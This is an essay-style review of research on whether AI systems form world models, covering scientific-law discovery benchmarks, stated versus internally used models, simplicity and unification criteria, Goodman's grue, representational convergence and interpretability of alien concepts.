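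The score depends only on how well the submitted program predicts experiments not shown to the model, including starting conditions outside the usual range, new interventions, and much longer runs. In systems without randomness, a program passes if its average error is below a tenth of the system's variation, even on the hardest group of tests. In one failure, a model's final program had 76% less error than its first attempt on the data the model had collected, but its prediction diverged when both populations started larger than the model had been able to test.

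GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24. Lack of data explains only some of the failures. In 268 of 490 failed attempts, the true program would have passed with its coefficients fitted to the experiments the model had run. The models often identified the right quantities but not the equations connecting them. They also tended to choose revisions that fitted the collected data better over ones that predicted better.

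A program can pass without matching the true one. Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 had different terms from the true program, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. Some of the differences may be only rewritings, but two programs can also predict about equally well while containing different hidden quantities. Ji and colleagues score predictions because different formulas can describe the same system. This is a sensible way to test whether a model works, but apart from the limit on coefficients, it doesn't reward simplicity.

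Their transfer experiments come closer to testing unification. After a model investigated one system, a fresh copy investigated a second system that shared a mechanism with the first. Copies that started with a correct program for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for copies without one. When the second system did not share a mechanism with the first, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. The benefit therefore seems to come from reusing the mechanism, not just from seeing a good example of a program.

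### Scoring the law separately from its predictions

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) scores a law's fit, scientific validity and structure separately. Its 118 problems come from current research in six disciplines. In the first half of the test, a language model proposes a formula for real data. The fit score is 50% if the formula predicts new data as well as the best published one, and 100% if it predicts perfectly. The validity score is the share of scientific requirements that the formula meets, or zero if the formula contains a lookup table or too many fitted constants.

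Real problems have no known true law, so the second half uses simulations. Each simulation follows a published formula with new terms added, and the model has to recover the altered formula by running experiments. A model scores 50% if it recovers only the published part and 100% if it recovers the complete formula.

| Model | Fit | Validity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3% | 82.9% | 72.5% |
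| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1% | 74.6% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0% | 81.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6% | 56.0% | 33.5% |

The best models do better on all three scores, but on a single problem the scores are only weakly related. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

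Some of the problems also require a kind of unification, because one formula must fit several groups of data, with only some of its constants changing between groups. In one problem, the model must find a law for how crystals bend light of different colours. It is given data on 11 materials, and the law is tested on three others. Nearly every model had lower validity on problems with several groups. GPT-6 scored 76.2% on these, compared with 88.2% on single-group problems.

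Models may also propose a good law and then fail to submit it. Huang and colleagues scored the formulas that models had considered before submitting and found that weaker models had often proposed laws as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones. A poor submission is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't have stated a better law.

A model may also recite from memory a law that it could never have discovered. Given only the names of the variables, Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce 44.1% of the published formulas, which is why the second half of the test uses altered formulas. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test that would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

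Other benchmarks check whether a formula has exactly the right form. One of them, LLM-SRBench, has 239 problems. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), LLM-SRBench replaces a formula's constants with adjustable parameters, then uses a language model to judge whether some values would make the formula equivalent to the true law. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports success rates below 10% on 128 of these problems for all the methods it compared. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) also scores form separately from numerical accuracy, because an accurate formula can have the wrong structure.

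Even this stricter test may not reward simplicity. If the true law is a straight line and the system proposes a parabola, a judge who applied the rule literally would accept the parabola, because setting one parameter to zero makes the two equivalent.

### Whether the system uses the model it states

In *Unsatz*, the submitted program makes the predictions, so the stated model is certainly the one used to make them. But when a language model states a law and then answers questions directly, its answers may not come from that law. Similarly, Claude's description of how it adds two numbers didn't match the pathways that researchers found.

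Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three can state Newton's law of gravity. For each of five simulated solar systems, the researchers listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked the models to fill in the other 440. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but not that the numbers were forces.

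Anyone who recognised the numbers as forces could do this from just one of them. In the researchers' published example, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun there is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), it is about 657, so the force should be 728/657 times as large, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them didn't give Newton's law. The formulas were simpler than those from the planetary transformer, but Vafa and colleagues caution that they used fewer solar systems, which may explain the difference.

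The test shows that a model that can state a law may still fail to use it where it applies, but the models might have used Newton's law if they had been told that the numbers were forces. They might have failed to recognise the quantity, or recognised it and made mistakes in writing out hundreds of values. Telling half of the models what the numbers meant would have separated these explanations. The result is also a poor guide to current models. GPT-6 often recovers less familiar laws in Huang and colleagues' tests, although there it can run code and is told what the variables mean.

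Another way to test whether a system uses the model it states is to check that its answers are consistent. If its predictions come from a single model of a molecule, they shouldn't depend on which standard notation the question uses. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan, Chen and Cho in which language models' predictions did change with the notation. Consistency doesn't prove that the stated model is in use, since a system could apply the same unstated heuristic every time. But inconsistent answers can't all come from one stated model unless the system sometimes misreads the question or misapplies the model.

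### A standalone world model that people can read

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) proposes building a world model that exists only in symbolic form, to avoid the gap between stated and internal models. It would contain enough knowledge to help solve hard scientific problems but would not be an agent with goals. People would study it roughly as they study a large piece of software or a physics textbook. It would be organized hierarchically so that a reader could find one topic without learning the rest.

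The first reason to think this is possible is that people already understand a complicated world with a very limited working memory, by breaking it into parts. A biologist can understand an organ in terms of tissues and a tissue in terms of cells, without thinking about all the cells at once. Each step is simple once the earlier steps are familiar. Ruthenis infers that the world's structure allows this.

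The second reason is that compression should find that structure. If many low-level facts share some information, the shortest description records that information once, at a higher level. A powerful enough compression process applied to varied data would therefore produce a hierarchy of reusable concepts.

To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language people understand, such as Python. The process might find another language that describes the world more compactly, but it would have to define that language in Python first, and the definition would count towards the total length. A neural network would be a long definition, because it would have to include every weight. The shortest definition should instead be a chain of small steps from familiar concepts to unfamiliar ones.

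Ruthenis accepts that earlier attempts to learn directly in symbolic form failed, and requires only the final output to be symbolic, not the search for it. How to produce that output is largely an open problem. It would require recognising the same concept in different settings and dividing raw data into comparable examples, and Ruthenis had no detailed method for either in 2025.

One weakness of the argument from compression is that the shortest description of the world may not be usable. If the basic laws of physics are simple, that description might be those laws plus a starting state, with no mention of cells or economies. Running it would take far too much computation to be useful. One reply is that predicting events further in the future requires more decimal places in the starting state, so describing some large-scale patterns directly could save bits. It is unclear which description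 would be shorter.

Short programs can also be hard to read, like the notoriously obscure winners of contests to write the shortest program for a task. Ruthenis expects some of this obscurity and hopes practical adjustments will deal with it. But a preference for short programs can also merge independent parts, as in the face-drawing program, so the process would probably need to reward good organisation directly.

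The argument from human understanding also has limits. One commenter points out that people can see that a large box won't fit inside a smaller one without a symbolic proof about volumes. Ruthenis concedes that parts of human world models may be accessible only to intuition, but thinks a model as understandable as our own would be good enough.

### Legg's theorem

Another commenter objects that a powerful world model cannot be simple, citing a theorem from Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. A predictor here is a program that reads the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

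K(*p*) > *n* − *c*

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *p* or *n*. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited data, time and memory.

The proof constructs a sequence that defeats the predictor:

1. Take any predictor *p*, and run it to see which digit it expects first.
2. Write down the other digit.
3. Run *p* on the sequence so far, write down the opposite of its prediction, and repeat forever.

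For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat is wrong every time on the sequence 101010…, which is about as simple as the predictor. In general, a program can generate such a sequence by running *p* and reversing each prediction, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*. But *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, so this one must have a complexity above *n*. Therefore *p* must have a complexity of nearly *n* or more.

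The bound is almost exact, because Legg shows that a predictor of complexity about *n* + 2 log₂ *n* can learn all these sequences. He also proves that beyond a certain *n*, probably around 1,000 bits, no one can prove within a given formal system that any particular predictor is this powerful.

Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, applies the theorem to language models. The algorithm that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but the trained model, which can learn many new patterns from its prompt, is very complicated. Wyeth thinks that a short algorithm for intelligence could exist but would become just as inscrutable after learning. A commenter on the essay attributes the complexity to the countless everyday facts an intelligent system must store, such as that tyres are usually black.

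One reply is that the real world may be a special case. The theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including those built to defeat them, whereas a world model has to describe only one world. Legg's own results support this reply, since a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit, at least from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. The sequences that require complex predictors therefore take so many steps to compute that we might never encounter one.

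However, that short predictor would be too slow to be practical. It tries every program up to a certain length and uses the first that matches the data so far. After 100 digits, it would have to try about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs, running each for up to that many steps. Legg adds that similar limits hold when the measure of complexity includes computing time. The special-case reply therefore shows that the theorem doesn't rule out a short model of our world, but not that such a model would be fast enough to use. It also doesn't show that a model can do without stored facts, because a predictor that only has to be right eventually can start with none.

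Ruthenis replies instead that a long model can still be well organised. Wikipedia is too complex for anyone to hold in mind, yet people use it easily because they need only a few articles at a time. The theorem sets a minimum length for a predictor but doesn't restrict how its parts are arranged, so this reply rebuts the claim that a powerful model must be an incomprehensible mess.

The reply is harder to reconcile with the plan to find such a model by compression. Wyeth points out that a fully compressed object looks like noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. It can still have meaning, just as a short program can be hard to compress and still make sense to someone who knows the language. But Wikipedia is easy to use partly because its articles restate definitions and summarise one another, so readers can start almost anywhere. A readable world model would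 probably need some of the same repetition, which would make it longer than the shortest possible model.

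## Whether criteria for human theories apply to machine representations

Beckmann and Queloz credit the circuit for modular addition with unifying many facts under one principle, and they cite Friedman and Kitcher in support. Both philosophers were writing about theories that people state, teach and argue over, but nobody states or teaches the weights of a network. Applying the same standards to both takes an argument with four premises:

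1. Simplicity and unification are worth having in a theory, for reasons we can identify.
2. Those reasons also hold for representations that a machine learns.
3. We can measure both qualities in a language that favours neither people nor machines.
4. A learned representation is enough like a theory for us to judge it as one.

A criterion may pass some of these tests and fail others, or pass only in a weaker form.

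### Learning theory and Occam's razor

Statistical learning theory is the standard mathematical framework for analysing how well a rule that fits some examples will do on new ones. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses it to defend a preference for simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. The defence concerns a learner's hypothesis class, the set of rules it may choose from, not the single rule it selects.

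The VC dimension measures the simplicity of a class of rules. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg (2026), in a second paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, imagines an underwater camera and a program that picks out the pictures of sea bass. The program uses only the relative size of the main object and the picture's average brightness, so every picture is a point in a square. Straight lines can label three points in all eight possible ways, unless the points are in a row. They can't label any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. If the program may draw curves of any complexity, the VC dimension is infinite. Such a program could have fitted any labels, so a good fit to the actual labels means little.

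When the VC dimension is finite and there are enough examples, every rule in the class will probably have nearly the same error rate on new examples as on the training examples. Call the largest gap ε. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors then gets

true error of the chosen rule ≤ true error of the best rule in the class + 2ε

because the chosen rule may be up to ε worse than it looked, and the best rule up to ε better. For a class of *N* rules and *m* examples, a standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

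ε ≤ √[ (ln *N* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m* ]

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 7 percentage points for a class of 1,000 rules and 21 for a class of 2¹²⁸.

The formula counts rules without regard to their length, so a thousand complicated rules chosen in advance get the same guarantee as a thousand simple ones. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a simple world model to a complicated one from the same class.

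Sterkenburg's second paper extends the defence to learners that choose among several classes and trade fit for simplicity. Suppose the best rule in the small class gets 12% of the training examples wrong, and the best in the large class gets 5% wrong. Adding each class's bound to its error rate gives 19% for the small class and 26% for the large one, so the learner should choose from the small class. With 100,000 examples, the totals fall to about 13% and 7%, so the learner should choose from the large class.

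These guarantees only compare the chosen rule with others in its class. If every rule in a simple class is bad, the learner will choose a bad one, although its high training error will probably show this. Prior knowledge about which rules might work therefore limits how simple the class should be.

Sterkenburg also reports a consensus among philosophers that statistical methods for choosing models are of limited help in choosing between scientific theories. AIC, for example, doesn't explain why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus to Ptolemy. So the statistical argument for simplicity, one of the most rigorous available, applies better to machine learning than to the grand scientific theories that are the best-known examples of simplicity.

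### Manski's doubts

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski calls the word "simplicity" vague and says he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He also asks whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions, and why scientists should choose one at all when they could report what each plausible hypothesis predicts.

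For example, Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that 67.1% of households responded to the main US employment survey in July 2025. Suppose 60% of the respondents to a survey with that response rate answer yes to a question. The simplest assumption is that the nonrespondents would have answered in the same proportions, which gives 60% for the whole population. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 73%. Surveying more people at the same response rate wouldn't narrow this range, so the precision of the 60% comes entirely from the assumption.

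Manski's doubts are an objection to treating simplicity as a sign of truth. They apply less to Sterkenburg, who makes no such claim, and to Myrvold, who argues that a unified theory draws extra support from the evidence. It is still reasonable to prefer limited flexibility when data are scarce, and to prefer theories that make one phenomenon informative about another. Manski's advice also applies to interpretability. If two world models fit a network's activations equally well, a researcher can report both instead of choosing the simpler one.

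### Which reasons apply to a network

Any learner with limited data can overfit, so a network also needs some restraint on its flexibility. But that restraint may not take the form that statistical learning theory describes. Sterkenburg concedes that the theory seems unable to explain why deep networks generalise. Their hypothesis classes are so rich that the usual guarantees are almost uninformative, as DeMoss and colleagues found with their own bound. The built-in bias that Mingard and colleagues measured could provide a similar restraint, since it favours some functions in a class over others without removing any. On that account, the relevant kind of simplicity is whatever the network's bias favours, which need not mean fewer parameters or laws.

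The guarantees also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. If someone moves the sea bass camera to a muddier river, the guarantees no longer hold, however simple the class. But an accurate patchwork of rules is most likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions, which is also where a good world model would be most useful.

The criterion of unification applies better to machine representations. If two kinds of case follow the same law, evidence about one is also evidence about the other, whether the learner is a person or a machine. Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for months and for ordinary numbers, so training on either should improve it for both. A network with two separate mechanisms would have to learn each from its own examples. If the cases don't share a law, though, using one mechanism for both would only cause errors.

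Other reasons for valuing simplicity come from human limitations, such as the limited memory, processing power, speed and attention that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention. A short law helps because a person can remember it, teach it and calculate with it. A network can store billions of numbers and use many of them at once, and it doesn't have to explain its world model to others. It is often limited most by the number of successive steps it can take, so several parallel estimates can work better than one short procedure.

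Ease of use is therefore a reason for explanations of a network to be brief, because people have to read them, but not for the network's own model to be brief. How brief an explanation should be depends on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it roughly.

### Choosing the hypothesis that rules out least

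Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues against favouring short hypotheses, even when the aim is to generalise. How well a hypothesis generalises depends on what it permits, not on how briefly someone writes it down. He recommends the "weakest" hypothesis, the one that rules out as little as possible while still meeting the requirements.

Suppose a cook has made a dish several times, always with basmati rice, and it has always turned out well. Two instructions fit this experience: "use basmati" and "use any long-grain rice". The first is shorter, but the second is weaker, and more useful to someone who has only jasmine rice.

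In Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic, a small task, choosing hypotheses by weakness alone improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500% over choosing them by simplicity alone. He argues that short hypotheses often generalise well anyway because a system with a finite vocabulary, under pressure to predict accurately, will tend to use its shortest expressions for weak constraints. For example, "rice" is a shorter instruction than "basmati rice" and rules out less.

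A prediction gains support by ruling out outcomes that then don't happen, but an instruction gains nothing by ruling out acceptable choices. This difference explains the apparent conflict between Bennett's preference for weaker hypotheses and the argument that a hypothesis gains support by allowing fewer outcomes. A world model has to make predictions, so weakness can't be its only standard. A model that ruled out nothing would never be wrong, but it would be useless. Bennett's criterion is better suited to detecting unnecessary conditions that a network has added, such as one that limits a rule to the wording used in training.

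Bennett defines weakness relative to a language, just as description length is relative to one. Replacing description length with weakness therefore doesn't remove the need for a fair language.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much depends on vocabulary. An object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before some future date, such as 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first observed after 2049.

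Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a language treats as basic, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. Suppose a language's basic words are "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would seem to depend on an arbitrary date.

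A network's features are a vocabulary that nobody chose, and they could include something like grue. The skin-lesion network might have a single feature that responds both to signs of malignancy and to rulers. "Diagnose cancer when this feature is active" is about as short as a rule can be in a language with a word for the feature, but in English the rule needs a sensible clause about signs of malignancy and an absurd one about rulers.

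Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, discusses a more extreme trick that makes any theory short. Write each law so that one side is zero, as in *F* − *ma* = 0. Square the left-hand sides, add them up and call the total Ξ. The total is zero only if every law holds, so the whole of physics becomes

Ξ = 0

The same trick works for a theory made of a thousand unrelated rules. It makes counts of hypotheses uninformative. It does the same to Kitcher's count of argument patterns, because every theory then has the same single pattern.

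Measures of intelligence have a similar weakness. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its performance across many environments, giving more weight to those that a short program can describe. According to Bennett, any software agent can be optimal by this measure if the machine that runs the programs is chosen to suit it. Dominitz and Manski conjecture that superintelligent machines might disagree about what "simplicity" means, as people already do.

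How long a network's world model looks depends on the language used to describe it. A convoluted model can look short when described in the network's own features, and a compact one can look long in Python or English because those languages lack the right words.

### Convergence between networks

The choice of vocabulary may be less arbitrary than Goodman's example suggests. If networks with different designs and training data all learn similar representations, those representations probably reflect something other than one network's quirks. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data.

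Later evidence supports a weaker version of the convergence claim. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, who corrected the similarity measures for model size. After the correction, the evidence for overall convergence was much weaker, but different models still represented the same things as close neighbours. For instance, two models might both place "cat" near "dog" but place them at different distances from "treaty".

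Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested whether models also agree about how context changes a concept. They used 23 language models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion weights. A model's activations for a word shift when the prompt changes from "Thinking of the following concept" to, say, the feelings that the word evokes. The researchers measured these shifts for about 1,000 words, then tried to predict them across models:

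1. Hold back a fifth of the words.
2. For each of these words, use one model to find which of the remaining words shift in a similar way.
3. In a second model, average the shifts of those remaining words, giving more weight to the more similar ones.
4. Compare the result with the held-back word's actual shift in the second model.

The predictions were significantly better than chance. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, also had shifts more like those of the most capable model (*r* = 0.78). The correlation with the number of weights was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. With a second measure of similarity, the correlations were 0.81 for MMLU score and 0.67 for the number of weights. Hu and colleagues can't rule out that the more capable models simply had better training data.

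This is good evidence against the idea that every network has a private vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the shared vocabulary is natural, because all these models learned from human writing and may have picked up its categories. Networks can also share a bad concept, since many of them could learn to associate rulers with cancer from the same photographs.

The main similarity measure ignores rotations of the activations by design, so two models can match perfectly even if their features lie along different directions. A match therefore doesn't determine which directions to treat as the basic terms of a description, and the description's length depends on that choice.

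The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect different learners to converge on similar representations. Most details of a system make no difference to anything far away, so a short summary contains nearly everything useful from a distance. For a gas in a sealed box, the summary might be its temperature, pressure and volume. Any learner predicting the box's effects on the rest of the room would benefit from the same few numbers. Grue looks unnatural by this standard, because the date when someone first saw an emerald makes no difference to how it reflects light.

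What belongs in the summary still depends on what the learner has to predict. The ruler was useful because the network only had to match the labels on its photographs. We should expect natural concepts mainly from networks that have to predict many different consequences of the same things.

### Concepts tied to measurement

Scorzato tries to base a fair language on what people can measure. He starts by observing that a single direct measurement gives one central value with a convex range of error around it, meaning that the range includes everything on a straight line between any two of its points. A thermometer may show 20 ± 1 °C, but no single reading means "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

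Now suppose someone first sees a green emerald at about midnight as 2050 begins, and the clock could be a minute off. In ordinary terms, the result is a single region: green, at around midnight. In Goodman's terms, the stone is grue if the time was just before midnight and bleen if it was just after, so the region splits in two. Someone who wants to claim that they measured grue directly has three options:

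- Enlarge the region to join the pieces, which lets in the possibility that the stone was blue.
- Keep only one piece, which claims more precision than the clock has.
- Propose a new directly measurable quantity, with new physics to support it, which makes the theory longer.

The first two options make the theory less accurate, and the third makes it more complex, so the green and grue theories are no longer equally good. Scorzato defines a theory's epistemic complexity as the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation, in any language. Equivalent formulations must be logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. The Ξ trick generally fails this test because nobody can measure Ξ with a single convex range of error.

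For networks, this suggests defining everything in terms of the data. The skin-lesion network's single feature would then add complexity, because its definition would have to specify how to recognise both malignancy and rulers from pixels. The approach suits the orbit networks even better, because they and the astronomer both start from measured positions.

The proposal requires finding the shortest formulation, which runs into the same difficulty as computing Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice researchers could only find upper bounds on its length. It is also unclear what a language model measures, since its inputs are words people have already chosen. Scorzato tests his rule by checking whether it describes the choices scientists agree on, and passing that test doesn't guarantee that the rule is neutral between scientists and machines.

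Comparisons of length are therefore most trustworthy when both models predict the same measured quantities and the difference is large. Some tests of unification avoid the problem because they don't need a vocabulary for the network's features. For example, researchers can check whether observing one planet improves a network's forecast for another without knowing how the network represents either. They still have to decide which cases count as different, but they can state that decision and vary it.

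### Concepts with no human counterpart

A fair measure of length would not make a network's concepts understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien" if they affect a model's behaviour but nobody could translate them into human terms. These differ from concepts that are merely unfamiliar, which people can learn with effort. The networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messy method until someone rearranged the numbers, so a concept that looks alien may become understandable once someone finds a better description.

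Research on how networks work assumes that alien concepts are rare or unimportant, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important about a network's behavior, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. The principle is a conjecture, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that it is true.

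Pierucci and colleagues start from the opposite possibility. They define a "xeno-representation" as a distinction that a model uses but that has no adequate human counterpart. Part of their case is mathematical. If a network's activations could take infinitely many values, there would be uncountably many ways to divide its possible states into two groups, but only countably many finite descriptions. Real networks have a finite number of states, *N*, and 2^*N* ways to divide them, most of which have no short description.

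This counting argument shows very little about what networks represent, because it applies equally to a pocket calculator. The part of a real network that computes a distinction is also a finite description of that distinction. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the possible divisions have no meaning for the model, and that whether trained models use any xeno-representations is an empirical question.

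Their argument about research methods is stronger. Probes find only what someone thought to look for, and researchers usually count even methods that start without labels as successful when people can name the results. The familiar concepts that researchers keep finding are therefore a biased sample. Convergence doesn't correct the bias, because two networks could converge on a distinction that people lack.

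Such a distinction could arise in an electronic nose, which identifies smells from the combined responses of an array of gas sensors. These sensors divide up chemicals differently from the human nose, so a network trained on their responses might use a category that is simple in terms of the sensors but has no word in any language.

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a direction in the activations, record when it is active and test what happens when they change it, without knowing what it means. They can then measure how many dimensions a representation uses, whether several tasks rely on the same component, and whether changing one part disturbs another. Researchers can therefore use these measures of simplicity, reuse and separation even if some of the network's concepts are alien to humans.

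Fracture is harder to judge without an interpretation, because two features might be unnecessary copies of one concept or might represent different things that happen to occur together. Researchers would have to find out whether one feature ever appears without the other and whether both have the same effects.

### Whether a representation is enough like a theory

The remaining premise is that a learned representation is enough like a theory to be judged by the same standards. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model can lack what is needed to understand a theory, and one of their examples is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. In 1913, Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits. When an electron jumps to an orbit closer to the nucleus, the atom emits light, and the energy lost in the jump determines the light's frequency.

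Bohr proposed that electrons have fixed orbits to explain why heated elements give off light at a few sharply defined frequencies, when classical physics predicted a continuous range. The orbits seem arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know this. Gupta and Pruthi follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that understanding a theory includes understanding the problem it was meant to solve. On this view, a system that only simulated the electrons would lack part of what a physicist understands, even if it predicted every jump between orbits.

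This is a good reason not to treat every world model as evidence of human-like understanding. But a standard for theories can still apply to a representation even if the system that has it doesn't understand the theory as a physicist would. Bohr's model, for example, is just as accurate and has just as many assumptions when the reader has never heard of spectral lines.

A machine representation resembles a theory only if it can be wrong, since a theory's claims can be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must contain information about the property, the network must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to meet all three. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten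 times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

A model can represent a thing without representing a law about it. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a mechanism can play the role of the missing principle. The circuit for modular addition does not state a principle, but it relies on true trigonometric identities and serves much of the purpose for which Friedman and Kitcher valued principles.

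One reviewer of Gupta and Pruthi's paper similarly suggests that a network might have learned the law of gravity in its weights without being able to write the formula. Another calls the paper's argument circular because it defines world models too narrowly to include abstract ideas, then faults them for leaving those ideas out. Gupta and Pruthi repeat their objection that a framework open to any abstraction is hard to falsify.

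Their worry is reasonable, but researchers can meet it by naming the abstraction in advance. In the domino computer, they could predict that a network represents whether the input is prime, look for that feature, and change it. If the network has a unified model, its forecast should change for all the dominoes whose fall depends on primality. If the forecast changes for only one domino or none, the researchers' prediction was wrong. This tests whether the concept organises the network's forecasts, not just whether a probe can read it.

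The modular addition circuit also differs from a human theory. Its weights work only for the modulus 113, whereas a person who understands the principle can switch to 12 or 59 without practice. Beckmann and Queloz call the circuit's kind of understanding "crystallised" because it stops adapting when training ends. The circuit has no counterpart to a theory's stated limits, its rivals or the problem that prompted it, so criteria that depend on these apply instead to stated world models and to the people or systems that revise them. Accuracy, scope, unification and organisation don't depend on them, and researchers can assess the circuit on these criteria by testing what it does.
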